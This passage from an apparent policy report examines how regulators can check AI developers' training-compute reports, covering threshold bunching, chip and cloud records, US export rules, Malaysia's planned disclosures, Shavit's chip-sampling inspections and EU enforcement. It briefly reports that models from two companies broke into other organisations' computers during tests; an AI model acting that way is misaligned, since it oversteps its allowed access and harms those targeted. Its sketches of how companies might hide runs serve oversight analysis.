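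A firm that really does stay at 49 employees isn't misleading anyone. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid a duty isn't either, unless it makes up for the missing compute with something the rule doesn't count.

The evidence on inspections comes from air pollution monitoring. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitoring stations take readings only every sixth day. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data and found that air quality in the same areas was significantly worse on the unmonitored days. The weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, so people's behaviour is the likely cause. Zou attributes the difference to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days. The cuts were largest when pollution was high and the city risked breaking the federal standard.

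Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the counties with the widest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining. Those industries may have been responsible, but this pattern doesn't prove it.

Local authorities sometimes control the pollution monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Most monitors passed, so the problem seems to be concentrated in a few places. However, choosing inspection dates at random doesn't help if the inspected party can switch off the instrument. Compute regulators have the same weakness when the developer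 holds the only usage logs.

It is not known whether AI developers' models cluster just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and public estimates of training compute are too rough to tell. If ten models each used 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the average error in Epoch AI's test-score method would spread their estimates from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵, on both sides of the European threshold, and hide the cluster. At 10²⁶, too few models have published estimates to show a pattern.

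The European Commission couldn't detect a cluster of models just below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold from its notices either, since they all come from above it. If it also collected estimates between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, it could compare their number with the number between 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵, a band of the same relative width. Without clustering, the two numbers should be roughly equal, with perhaps a few more in the lower band because smaller models are more common. If the Commission received 20 reports from the lower band and five from the upper, chance would be a poor explanation, since 20 or more of 25 reports would fall in the lower band only about once in 500 times if both bands were equally likely. The Commission would still have to find out whether the companies in the lower band had trained smaller models, moved work outside the official count or given false figures.

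### Reducing the incentive to distort

Graduated duties remove the sudden jump in cost that French firms face at 50 employees. Suppose instead that the full duties, costing €30 million, begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that every 10²⁴ FLOP of training is worth €4 million in profit. A developer that wants to use 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would lose €20 million in profit by staying just below the threshold but save €30 million in duties, so it stays below. The same is true of any developer planning to use between 10²⁵ and 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

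If the duties instead cost €3 million for each 10²⁴ FLOP above the threshold, up to €30 million at 2 × 10²⁵, cutting a run to avoid them would always cost more than it saved, so no developer would do it. But a model slightly above the threshold would have only a fraction of the safeguards. A regulator could reduce that risk by starting the cheapest duty, notification, at a much lower compute level and adding the expensive ones gradually.

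Several indicators are harder to distort than one. In the imitation example, a firm pays 3 to look small and gains 6. If the regulator also watched electricity contracts and hiring, and disguising each cost another 3, imitation would cost a firm 9, more than the 6 it gains, so no firm would imitate. The regulator would then need to inspect only the 24 firms that look large.

More indicators can also reduce waste in the signal-jamming example. If the regulator adds a second indicator as noisy as the first, it gives each a weight of one third. The firm then distorts each by 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spends a total of €1.8 million, down from €2 million. The regulator's estimate also improves. If the regulator instead used a single indicator as accurate as the two combined, the firm would spend €3.6 million.

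Watching several indicators helps only if the firm has to pay separately to disguise each one. Postponing a project reduces chip orders, electricity use and hiring all at once, so watching all three adds little to watching one. The company in Bagwell and Ramey's model similarly adjusts its price and advertising together. A regulator should look for indicators that a single decision can't change all at once and combine them into one score, since separate pass marks have the weakness that Singh and colleagues found in checklists.

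**Unpredictable checks** deal with the problem Zou found. Suppose a regulator reviews developers every March, and a developer has to hold back its chip orders for three months to look small. Waiting costs €1 million a month, and escaping the review's attention is worth €6 million, so the developer waits. If the regulator picks the month at random, which takes the same amount of work, each month of waiting reduces the chance of being seen by only one in twelve. That reduction is worth €0.5 million, less than the €1 million it costs, so the developer orders its chips when it needs them.

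Continuous monitoring goes further because it covers every day. *Informed Enforcement* examined the introduction of real-time air pollution monitors in China. Officials took more action against local firms and chose their targets better, and overall pollution fell. Pollution is easier to monitor than a training plan, though, because a monitor measures the harm directly. Chip activity shows how much computing a developer is doing but reveals little about what it plans to do next.

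**Commitments about how the regulator will use information** can help with both imitation and the ratchet effect. In the example with 24 large plans, suppose the regulator promises to inspect slightly more than half of the firms that look small, whatever it finds. Firms with large plans then no longer gain by imitating small ones, so all 24 look large. The regulator inspects them and about 28 of the other 56, at a total cost of about 104, compared with 160 without the promise. With only eight large plans, the promise would cost about 88, slightly more than the 80 that the regulator loses by inspecting nobody.

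As with audits of compute reports, the regulator's promise to inspect is hard to keep because the 28 extra inspections never find anything. The regulator could make the promise more credible by writing the inspection rate into its rules and publishing the number of inspections each year.

The regulator could counter the ratchet effect by promising that, for a fixed period, it won't tighten the rules in response to anything a developer discloses. Freixas and colleagues show that a planner that can make binding promises never does worse than one that can't, because it can always promise to do what it would have done anyway. But they doubt that real planners can bind themselves, because a planner can change the terms at will, a successor may ignore them, and new information may arrive that nobody foresaw.

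An AI regulator faces a further difficulty because it can't promise to ignore evidence of serious danger. Any promise it made would need an exception for emergencies, and developers would worry about how often the regulator would use it. A more limited promise may be more believable. The regulator could promise to change its threshold only at scheduled reviews, like the one California's Department of Technology must conduct every year, and to base any change on data from the whole industry. A developer that disclosed a more efficient method would then know that the rule would stay the same at least until the next review, and that its report would be only one of many behind any change.

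## Checking reports against hardware and training records

A company that reports 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run may control enough chips to have performed three times as much. A regulator can compare the reported figure with what the chips could have performed and ask how the company used the remaining capacity. The comparison shows how much computing the report leaves unexplained, but it can't prove that the report is true.

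### Accounting for the chips

Suppose a company controls 50,000 H100 chips and reports a single training run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. By the hardware formula, at 35 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform:

50,000 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35 = 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That leaves 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than nine times the European threshold. A remainder of this size is normal, because companies also use their chips to serve users and run experiments.

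The regulator can ask the company to account for the remainder in chip-hours, which avoids guessing the utilisation of every activity. The 50,000 chips provide 108 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the reported run needs about 32 million of them. The company's answer might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Reported training run | 32 |
| Serving users | 40 |
| Experiments and small models | 22 |
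| Repairs and idle time | 6 |
| Unexplained | 8 |

The unexplained 8 million chip-hours are 7 per cent of the total, but at 35 per cent utilisation they would be enough for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. A company with this many chips therefore has to explain about 93 per cent of its chip-hours before the regulator can rule out a hidden run of that size.

Regulators also need to check a company's explanations of how it used its chips. If the company serves a model with 100 billion parameters at 10 per cent utilisation, 40 million chip-hours should produce about 70 trillion tokens. If it billed customers for only 35 trillion, half of those chip-hours remain unexplained. The company might reply that it kept chips ready for busy periods, which regulators could check against hourly usage logs.

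The company can also hide computing inside the reported run by understating its utilisation. If it reports 25 per cent utilisation when the run achieved 35, the run appears to need 45 million chip-hours instead of 32 million. The difference would cover a second run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As with estimates near the threshold, the best check is the company's utilisation on earlier runs.

### Sales, electricity, satellite images and estimates

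All of this assumes the regulator knows how many chips the company controls. Sales records are the natural starting point. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world able to make chips with features small enough for efficient AI training. He proposes tracking each chip from the factory to its owner and recording it in a directory, which owners would have to update when they resold or destroyed a chip.

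A chip directory would work better for new chips than for old ones. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and governments may not be able to find them all. Ownership also doesn't show who uses the chips, because a company that owns 50,000 may rent them all to one that owns none.

Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so 50,000 of them could draw 35 megawatts before counting the rest of the computers, the network and the cooling. If those bring the total to between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a data centre drawing 60 megawatts could be running 40,000 to 60,000 chips. The 20,000 chips in that range could perform 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so a regulator relying on electricity use alone could miss a training run more than five times the European threshold.

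Changes in power use over time may reveal more than total power use. Heim and colleagues cite studies in which software identified types of computing job from power readings alone, with about 95 per cent accuracy. These studies covered general high-performance computing, so they don't show that the method would work on the largest AI clusters.

Satellite images can show when a company built a data centre, how much cooling equipment it installed and where the site connects to the grid. This helps a regulator find sites the company didn't report and estimate how much power they could use. But the images don't show how many chips are inside, or whether those chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

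Independent estimates of training compute are based on the model rather than the data center. They are rough at best and mostly unavailable for recent models. Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, so regulators have almost no published figures to compare with reports on the closed models that leading companies released in 2026. If a company never releases a model, there are no public test scores from which to estimate its compute.

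### What cloud providers can check

If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's records are better evidence than any of these. Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the billing data. A customer that rented only enough chips to perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can't have trained a model above the European threshold with that provider.

This lets a provider ignore most customers, if the cut-off is right. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. But if utilisation is measured against the chip's 16-bit peak speed, about 38,000 would be enough, so a provider that checked only customers with at least 60,000 chips could miss such a run.

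Providers should also record how fast a customer is computing, because the total at one provider may be only part of a run. Suppose a developer rents 45,000 H100s from each of three providers in turn, for 30 days each. At 35 per cent utilisation, each provider sees about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under California's threshold of 10²⁶, although the whole run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶. But each provider can also see that the customer was computing fast enough to reach the threshold in 74 days. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers share limited information to detect such cases. The developer also has to move its partly trained model from one provider to the next, which could show up in the providers' measurements of data sent in and out.

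Heim and colleagues describe how a provider might use its records to check what a customer is doing:

1. The provider identifies which of its hardware could train a leading model efficiently.
2. It collects readings from known jobs on that hardware and trains software to tell the types apart.
3. It verifies the identity of each customer that wants the hardware and asks what the customer will use it for.
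4. It compares the answer with the software's classification and investigates if they disagree or the software is unsure.

In one study, software trained on data from more than 3,000 computing jobs could tell ten model designs apart with 95 per cent accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and no customer was trying to fool them.

An error rate of 5 per cent is also high when hidden runs are rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which five are undeclared training runs. The software would flag about five real cases and 50 innocent ones, so about 91 per cent of the flagged jobs would be false alarms. The provider could ask customers about all 55 jobs, but it shouldn't report them all to a regulator as suspects.

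Regulators could also use the records to test a developer's claim that it trained six small models instead of one large one. Chips that work on the same model exchange data constantly. If 20,000 chips were really training six models side by side, the network readings should show six groups. The readings are less useful if the developer says it trained the models one after another on all the chips, because that would look much like one long run.

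A government could go further and forbid providers from supplying enough chips for a reportable run until the customer proves that it has notified the regulator. This would make it harder for developers to start such a run without notice. But the rule would depend heavily on providers to enforce it, and some have reasons to ignore violations.

Heim and colleagues warn that when the compute provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". In 2024, for example, OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, as did Anthropic to Amazon. If an honest report causes a delay that costs the developer €18 million in profit, a provider that receives part of that profit loses money too. Heim and colleagues recommend inspecting such providers more closely, and perhaps licensing them. They would also consider limiting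 the partnerships themselves.

A compute provider with no stake in the developer has less to gain from collusion, but it still doesn't want to lose a customer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the developer uses several providers, collusion is harder because all of them would have to give consistent false records, but each provider also has records of a smaller share of the developer's compute use.

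### The American rule on remote access

The US government began requiring some checks on data centres' customers in November 2026, although for a different purpose. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that proposed reporting requirements in 2024, announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

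The rule concerns companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to these companies, but it was less clear whether they could rent the same chips abroad. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance".

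Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed as the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s have a total TPP of 12 million. The Vanguard USA (2026) puts the number of chips at about 750, citing TechCrunch.

This limits the speed of the hardware, and the limit is low compared with training thresholds. At 35 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would take almost 15 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that an earlier rule, which the government never enforced and has now repealed, would have let companies export small orders more than twice as large without a licence.

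Splitting the chips between sites doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share their computing work. The rule also applies after delivery, so the operator of a foreign data centre needs permission if it starts renting too many of its chips to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

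The customer checks are most relevant to compute reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies or people from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Unlike Milgrom's buyers, regulators of training compute mostly lack the power to assume the worst when a developer withholds information.

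Suppliers also have to look beyond the immediate customer. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says the rule covers a data centre whose customer is not from a restricted country but is training a model for a company that is. A cloud provider's billing records don't show what the customer is training or for whom, so someone has to ask.

The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, if the supplier files a report with BIS. Billing records alone also can't establish whether a system recommends content or generates it.

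Another part of the rule produces regular data on chip shipments. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports such shipments to BIS every month. The reports list the companies involved, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. BIS could use them to add up the chips an American developer has placed in those five countries, but not to learn what the developer does with the chips.

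None of this requires a company to report a training run. The company with 50,000 H100s would have no obligations under the remote-access rule if it kept them in Texas and rented none to foreign customers.

BIS may also face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale, the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. If a court decided that BIS needed that authority, the checks on existing data centres would be the part of the rule most vulnerable to challenge.

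### Malaysia's planned disclosures

Malaysia, now a major location for data centres, wants to collect chip and power records itself. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 12 November 2026 that a law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government also wants to know where each data centre is and which companies are behind it. At the time, 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects were operating.

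Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then sent them abroad. Officials could detect this by comparing import records with power records. If a data centre imported 10,000 H100s, with a combined rated power of 7 megawatts, but used only 1 megawatt, officials would have good reason to visit.

Smaller discrepancies would prove much less. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that nobody can count chips accurately from power use alone. Chips seldom draw exactly their rated power, data centres differ in their other equipment, and operators may import chips long before they switch them on. Reliable checks would need physical counts or a way to track each chip. The minister has not said whether the law will require serial numbers or inspections.

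The plan is also narrower than it first appeared. Operators would have to declare only chips subject to American export controls, according to a written reply from Johari reported in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A data centre could hold thousands of chips from other countries that never appear in the records. The Digital Ministry expects to present a bill in 2027, so the requirement is not yet in force.

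Some data centre operators provide only the building, power and cooling for customers' own machines. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times said that these operators may know little about who ultimately uses the chips, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators.

A regulator can use sales records held by another country only if that country shares them. The Malaysian government, for example, knows less about who buys imported chips than the sellers do. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that on 1 December Johari asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, telling Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips."

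### Checking the training run itself

Hardware records show how much computing a company could have done. Shavit proposes checking training records to find out what it did. His method has three parts: chips that save samples of the model they are working on, a detailed record of each run, and a list of all the chips so that inspectors can pick some at random.

During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's parameters in its memory. At random moments, built-in software would pause the chip, copy its piece to storage and calculate a hash, which is a short code computed from the data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same code. The chip would keep the hash where its owner can't alter it, or send it to a server the inspector trusts. The pauses would have to be random because a developer that knew the time in advance could swap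 in a harmless model just before.

The saved piece is of little use on its own, so the developer must also keep a "training transcript" of every run. The transcript contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved at regular intervals. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce a transcript of training that leads to the hashed piece of the model.

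The inspector then checks the transcript by repeating parts of the run. The inspector trains the model from one checkpoint to the next on the recorded data and compares the result with the developer's version of the second checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because small hardware variations build up during training, so the inspector accepts a difference below a set limit. If the transcript passes, the inspector can calculate the compute from the model's size and the amount of data.

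Developers wouldn't want to hand over their data and models. Shavit suggests that they first give the inspector only hashes of the training transcript, then load the real files onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, which would run the checks and report whether they passed.

The method could also settle the claim about six models trained one after another. A new model starts from random parameters, while a continued one starts from the parameters the previous run ended with. Shavit would require developers to generate the starting parameters from a short number using a known procedure, which an inspector can repeat. If the second "model" began with the final parameters of the first, it would fail this test, and the inspector could add the compute from the two runs together.

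A developer could still try to forge a transcript that leads to the right piece of the model but shows different data or settings. Researchers designed the original version of this check, called "proof of learning", to settle who owns a model, and others later found ways to fool it. Detecting forgeries is harder in Shavit's case because the developer has the real transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training. He leaves a provably secure method to future research.

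As a defence against forgery, Shavit (2023) suggests recording a hash of the data and settings before training starts. The developer can't yet know which parameters the run will produce or when the chips will save them, so it can't prepare a forgery to match. This doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training. The defence therefore covers less of a typical run now than it did in 2023.

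No published trial seems to have tested the whole method on a training run as large as today's largest, so its real cost and accuracy are unknown. Shavit thinks developers would accept an extra cost of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent, but he hadn't measured either. A single checkpoint can take up terabytes, and the developer would have to store many checkpoints until an inspection.

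The H100 and some other existing chips have a protected area that can confirm facts about a job without revealing its code or data, which might eventually make checks cheaper. Heim and colleagues say a developer might use it to prove how much compute a run took. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested such checks in commercial use, and there had been less work on checking training than on checking finished models.

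### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. Suppose they choose 1 per cent of a company's chips at random, and 300 chips hold evidence of a hidden run. The chance of missing any one of those chips is 0.99. The chance of missing all 300 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 0.05, so the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. In general, if they inspect a share f of the chips and k chips hold evidence, the chance of detection is:

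1 − (1 − f)^k

Large runs are easier to detect because they use more chips. Inspecting 1 per cent of all chips gives a 63 per cent chance of detecting a run if 100 chips hold evidence of it, and makes detection almost certain if 1,000 do.

A company needs about 3,700 H100s to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. If each chip saves a piece of the model every ten days on average, nearly all of them will hold evidence of the run by the end. If the company has 50,000 chips in total, inspecting about 40 at random would then give a 95 per cent chance of finding the run. Using fewer chips for longer does very little to help the company hide it, because inspectors return regularly and have more chances to pick each chip.

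Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end. He assumed H100s working at full speed and the same rate of saving:

| Size of run | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
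| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Too few chips for such a run | 60 | 6,020 |

The last column could represent all the AI chips in the world. Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to examine 232,000 chips a year, assuming a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP and a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The workload would grow with the number of chips.

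Inspectors would check each chosen chip's serial number, read its saved hashes and look for signs of tampering. Owners with enough time could probably defeat a chip's built-in protections, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave physical damage. Companies that didn't want inspectors in their data centres could send the chosen chips to a neutral site.

Companies can make a hidden training run harder to detect by splitting it among themselves. If ten companies each own 50,000 chips and use 370 of them for the run, inspecting 40 chips at only one company has a 26 per cent chance of finding it. Inspecting 40 at each company restores the 95 per cent chance, so Shavit recommends treating all the companies as one large owner.

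The formula also applies to transcripts. If a developer divides its run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 1,000 segments and forges 50 of them, an inspector who repeats 60 at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one forgery. Repeating those 60 segments, or 6 per cent of the run, would cost roughly $1.7 million at Heim and Koessler's price. A good enough forgery could still pass when the inspector repeats it.

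### Why a proven run doesn't rule out another

Suppose the company with 50,000 chips provides a perfect transcript of its reported run, and the inspector confirms that the run took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 35 per cent utilisation, 15,000 of the chips could have done this in 90 days. The transcript doesn't show what the other 35,000 were doing. Shavit similarly points out that companies that voluntarily publish hashes of their transcripts could still have trained other models that they didn't disclose.

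Only a check that covers every chip can show that there was no second, hidden training run. If the list of chips is complete, the company can't choose which ones the inspector sees, and any saved piece of a model without a training transcript gives the inspector reason to ask questions. If the company keeps 4,000 chips off the list and uses only those for the hidden run, inspecting every listed chip would find nothing.

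Exemptions create a similar gap. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit found no simple way to distinguish this work on a chip from training. He would exempt some chips from saving samples until someone finds one. Older chips may also lack the necessary security features. The inspector's conclusion then applies only to the chips the company allows them to monitor.

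### Could a company hide a large run?

One view is that the largest undeclared runs would be hard to hide because they need so much equipment. Shavit notes that they leave a "large physical and logistical footprint" and that usually only big organisations can carry them out. To perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a company needs about 37,000 H100s, with a combined rated power of 26 megawatts before cooling. The chip maker, the electricity supplier, the builders and the company's own staff would all know something about the project.

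This argument is good against a secret data centre but much weaker against a secret run in a known one. The company with 50,000 chips would need three-quarters of them for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and would struggle to explain that as experiments. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 7 per cent of them, about the same as the unexplained remainder in the first example. At a company with 500,000 chips, the same run would need less than 1 per cent, and ordinary errors in the accounts could be larger than that.

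Researchers are working on ways to train one model across distant sites, which would make the size of the largest data centre a poorer guide to the size of the largest training run. An inspector looking for one very large site could then miss a run spread across several ordinary ones. BIS's rule addresses this by counting linked data centres together, but BIS first has to know that they are linked.

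Spreading a run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of operations it needs. With the same chips at the same utilisation, it takes as many chip-hours, or more if slower connections between sites leave chips idle. Inspectors who picked chips at random from a complete list would be as likely to find the run as if it were in one building. For the company with 500,000 chips, inspecting about 400 would be enough, but only if those chips saved the samples that Shavit describes.

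## Information requests, auditors and whistleblowers

No law in force requires chips to save samples of the models they train, so a regulator that doubts a compute report has to start by asking the company about it. Suppose a company estimated 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its 60-day training run, sent no notice and released the model in Europe. An outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be too rough to prove a breach, but it would give the European Commission a reason to ask questions.

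### From a question to a fine

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, prefers to start informally. The Commission calls the office's technical discussions with providers "a first tool of choice". In a meeting, the office can quickly clear up a mistake about what to count, but the company also learns which figure the office doubts.

The European Commission's first formal step is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask a provider for its technical documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance, which could include chip logs, the compute calculation and emails about the planned run. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. A company remains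 fully responsible for a reply written by its lawyers.

A company that sent no notice has told the Commission nothing that could be false. Once it receives a request about its compute, it has to give a figure. The fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer has the same upper limit as the fine for failing to notify. (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower limit for failing to answer, but the text of Article 101 published by the European Commission has only one limit.)

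The Commission would still have to prove intent or negligence, but a false answer is easier to prove than a missed notice because officials can compare the figure with the company's own records. If the company replied "9.0 × 10²⁴" when it had already logged 1.17 × 10²⁵, it would struggle to call that a forecasting error. To prove a missed notice, officials must work out when the company could first have foreseen that it would pass the threshold.

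Article 91 covers requests to the model's provider only. The Commission can ask a developer for copies of its cloud invoices, but it cannot use the article to demand the originals from the cloud company. Its powers to enter premises are also limited. Mondaq describes inspections and interviews for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but lists only requests and evaluations for the models themselves. It is unclear whether officials inspecting a chatbot could also examine the training records of the model behind it.

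If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. An evaluation can show what a model can do, but it is poor evidence of how much compute was used to train it. Suppose the evaluators learn that the model has 120 billion parameters. By the formula 6 × P × D, it passed the threshold if it trained on more than 13.9 trillion tokens, but the evaluators can't learn how many tokens the company used by testing the model. They need the training records, which the Commission would have to request under Article 91.

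Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law. A company might commit to recording its compute utilisation daily and reporting every change to its training plan, which could be more useful to the Commission than a fine for one late notice.

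The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can fine a company for a missed notice or a misleading answer without testing the model.

### The first requests

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, three days after Borak's report. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

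Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first asked how companies keep their models safe and secure, use independent evaluators, and monitor models already on the market. The second demanded summaries of training data and an account of how companies comply with copyright law, and went to companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in the AI Office's informal discussions. Mondaq says more than 30 companies received the second set, whereas Borak gives that number for both sets combined.

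None of these accounts mentions training compute or missed notices. The requests are not public, so one could include a question about compute, but there is no evidence that any does.

The Commission didn't name the companies at first. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Models from both companies had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission is less likely to hear of an undeclared training run this way because, unlike a break-in, a run slightly above the threshold has no victim who may notice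 and complain.

Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents. Two days later, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, and noted that a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a fine or a formal finding.

The incidents also raised the question of when the Act starts to apply. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules while a company is testing a model, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. The official was talking about hacking incidents, but a company might cite the remark to argue that it owes no notice during training. The duty to notify would make little sense if it began only after testing, because Article 52 refers to models that will meet the condition.

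Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access.

Companies that do not sign the EU's voluntary code of practice may receive more requests for information and access, according to the Commission's guidelines, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), which quotes the guidelines, gives Meta as an example of a company that declined to sign.

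### What 36 people can check

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. If each works 220 days a year, the unit has 7,920 working days a year. If it spends a quarter of them on compute, and one thorough check of a company's calculation, logs and invoices takes 60 days, it could check 33 reports a year. That would cover every model above the European threshold on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, but only a fifth of the number of models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028.

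The unit could therefore check a good share of the reports if it concentrated on companies near the threshold, which have a reason to misreport. But its main job is to test models, and the hacking incidents have given it plenty of other work. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities also takes different skills from finding missing chip-hours in a company's accounts. The Commission could hire outside specialists for that, though many people who understand large training runs work for the companies that carry them out.

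Physical inspection of the world's chips would be beyond a unit of this size, since Shavit's estimate was 232 inspectors.

### Private auditors in Illinois

A regulator with too few staff can require companies to hire auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois is the only one of the three American states with frontier AI laws to do so. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

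The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety and is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the premises and forbid it to take notes or copies.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's provisions on safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The auditor's report must describe any significant breaches, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain what the auditor examined and how. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with trade secrets and security details removed. State officials get the same edited copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence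 Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

The act doesn't list compute records among the items the auditor must examine. Training compute appears only in the definition of a frontier model, which uses the same threshold as California's, 10²⁶ operations. An auditor could still have good reason to check it. If a developer publishes a transparency report for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but not for one it says used 9 × 10²⁵, the auditor would have to check the second model's compute to confirm that it needs no report. The auditor's right to all necessary materials should cover the logs, but an auditor who accepted the company's list of frontier models would not ask for them.

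A company that puts the training compute of its only large model at 9 × 10²⁵ operations wouldn't have to hire an auditor. If that figure is wrong, the audit system wouldn't detect the error, because the duty to hire an auditor depends on the same figure.

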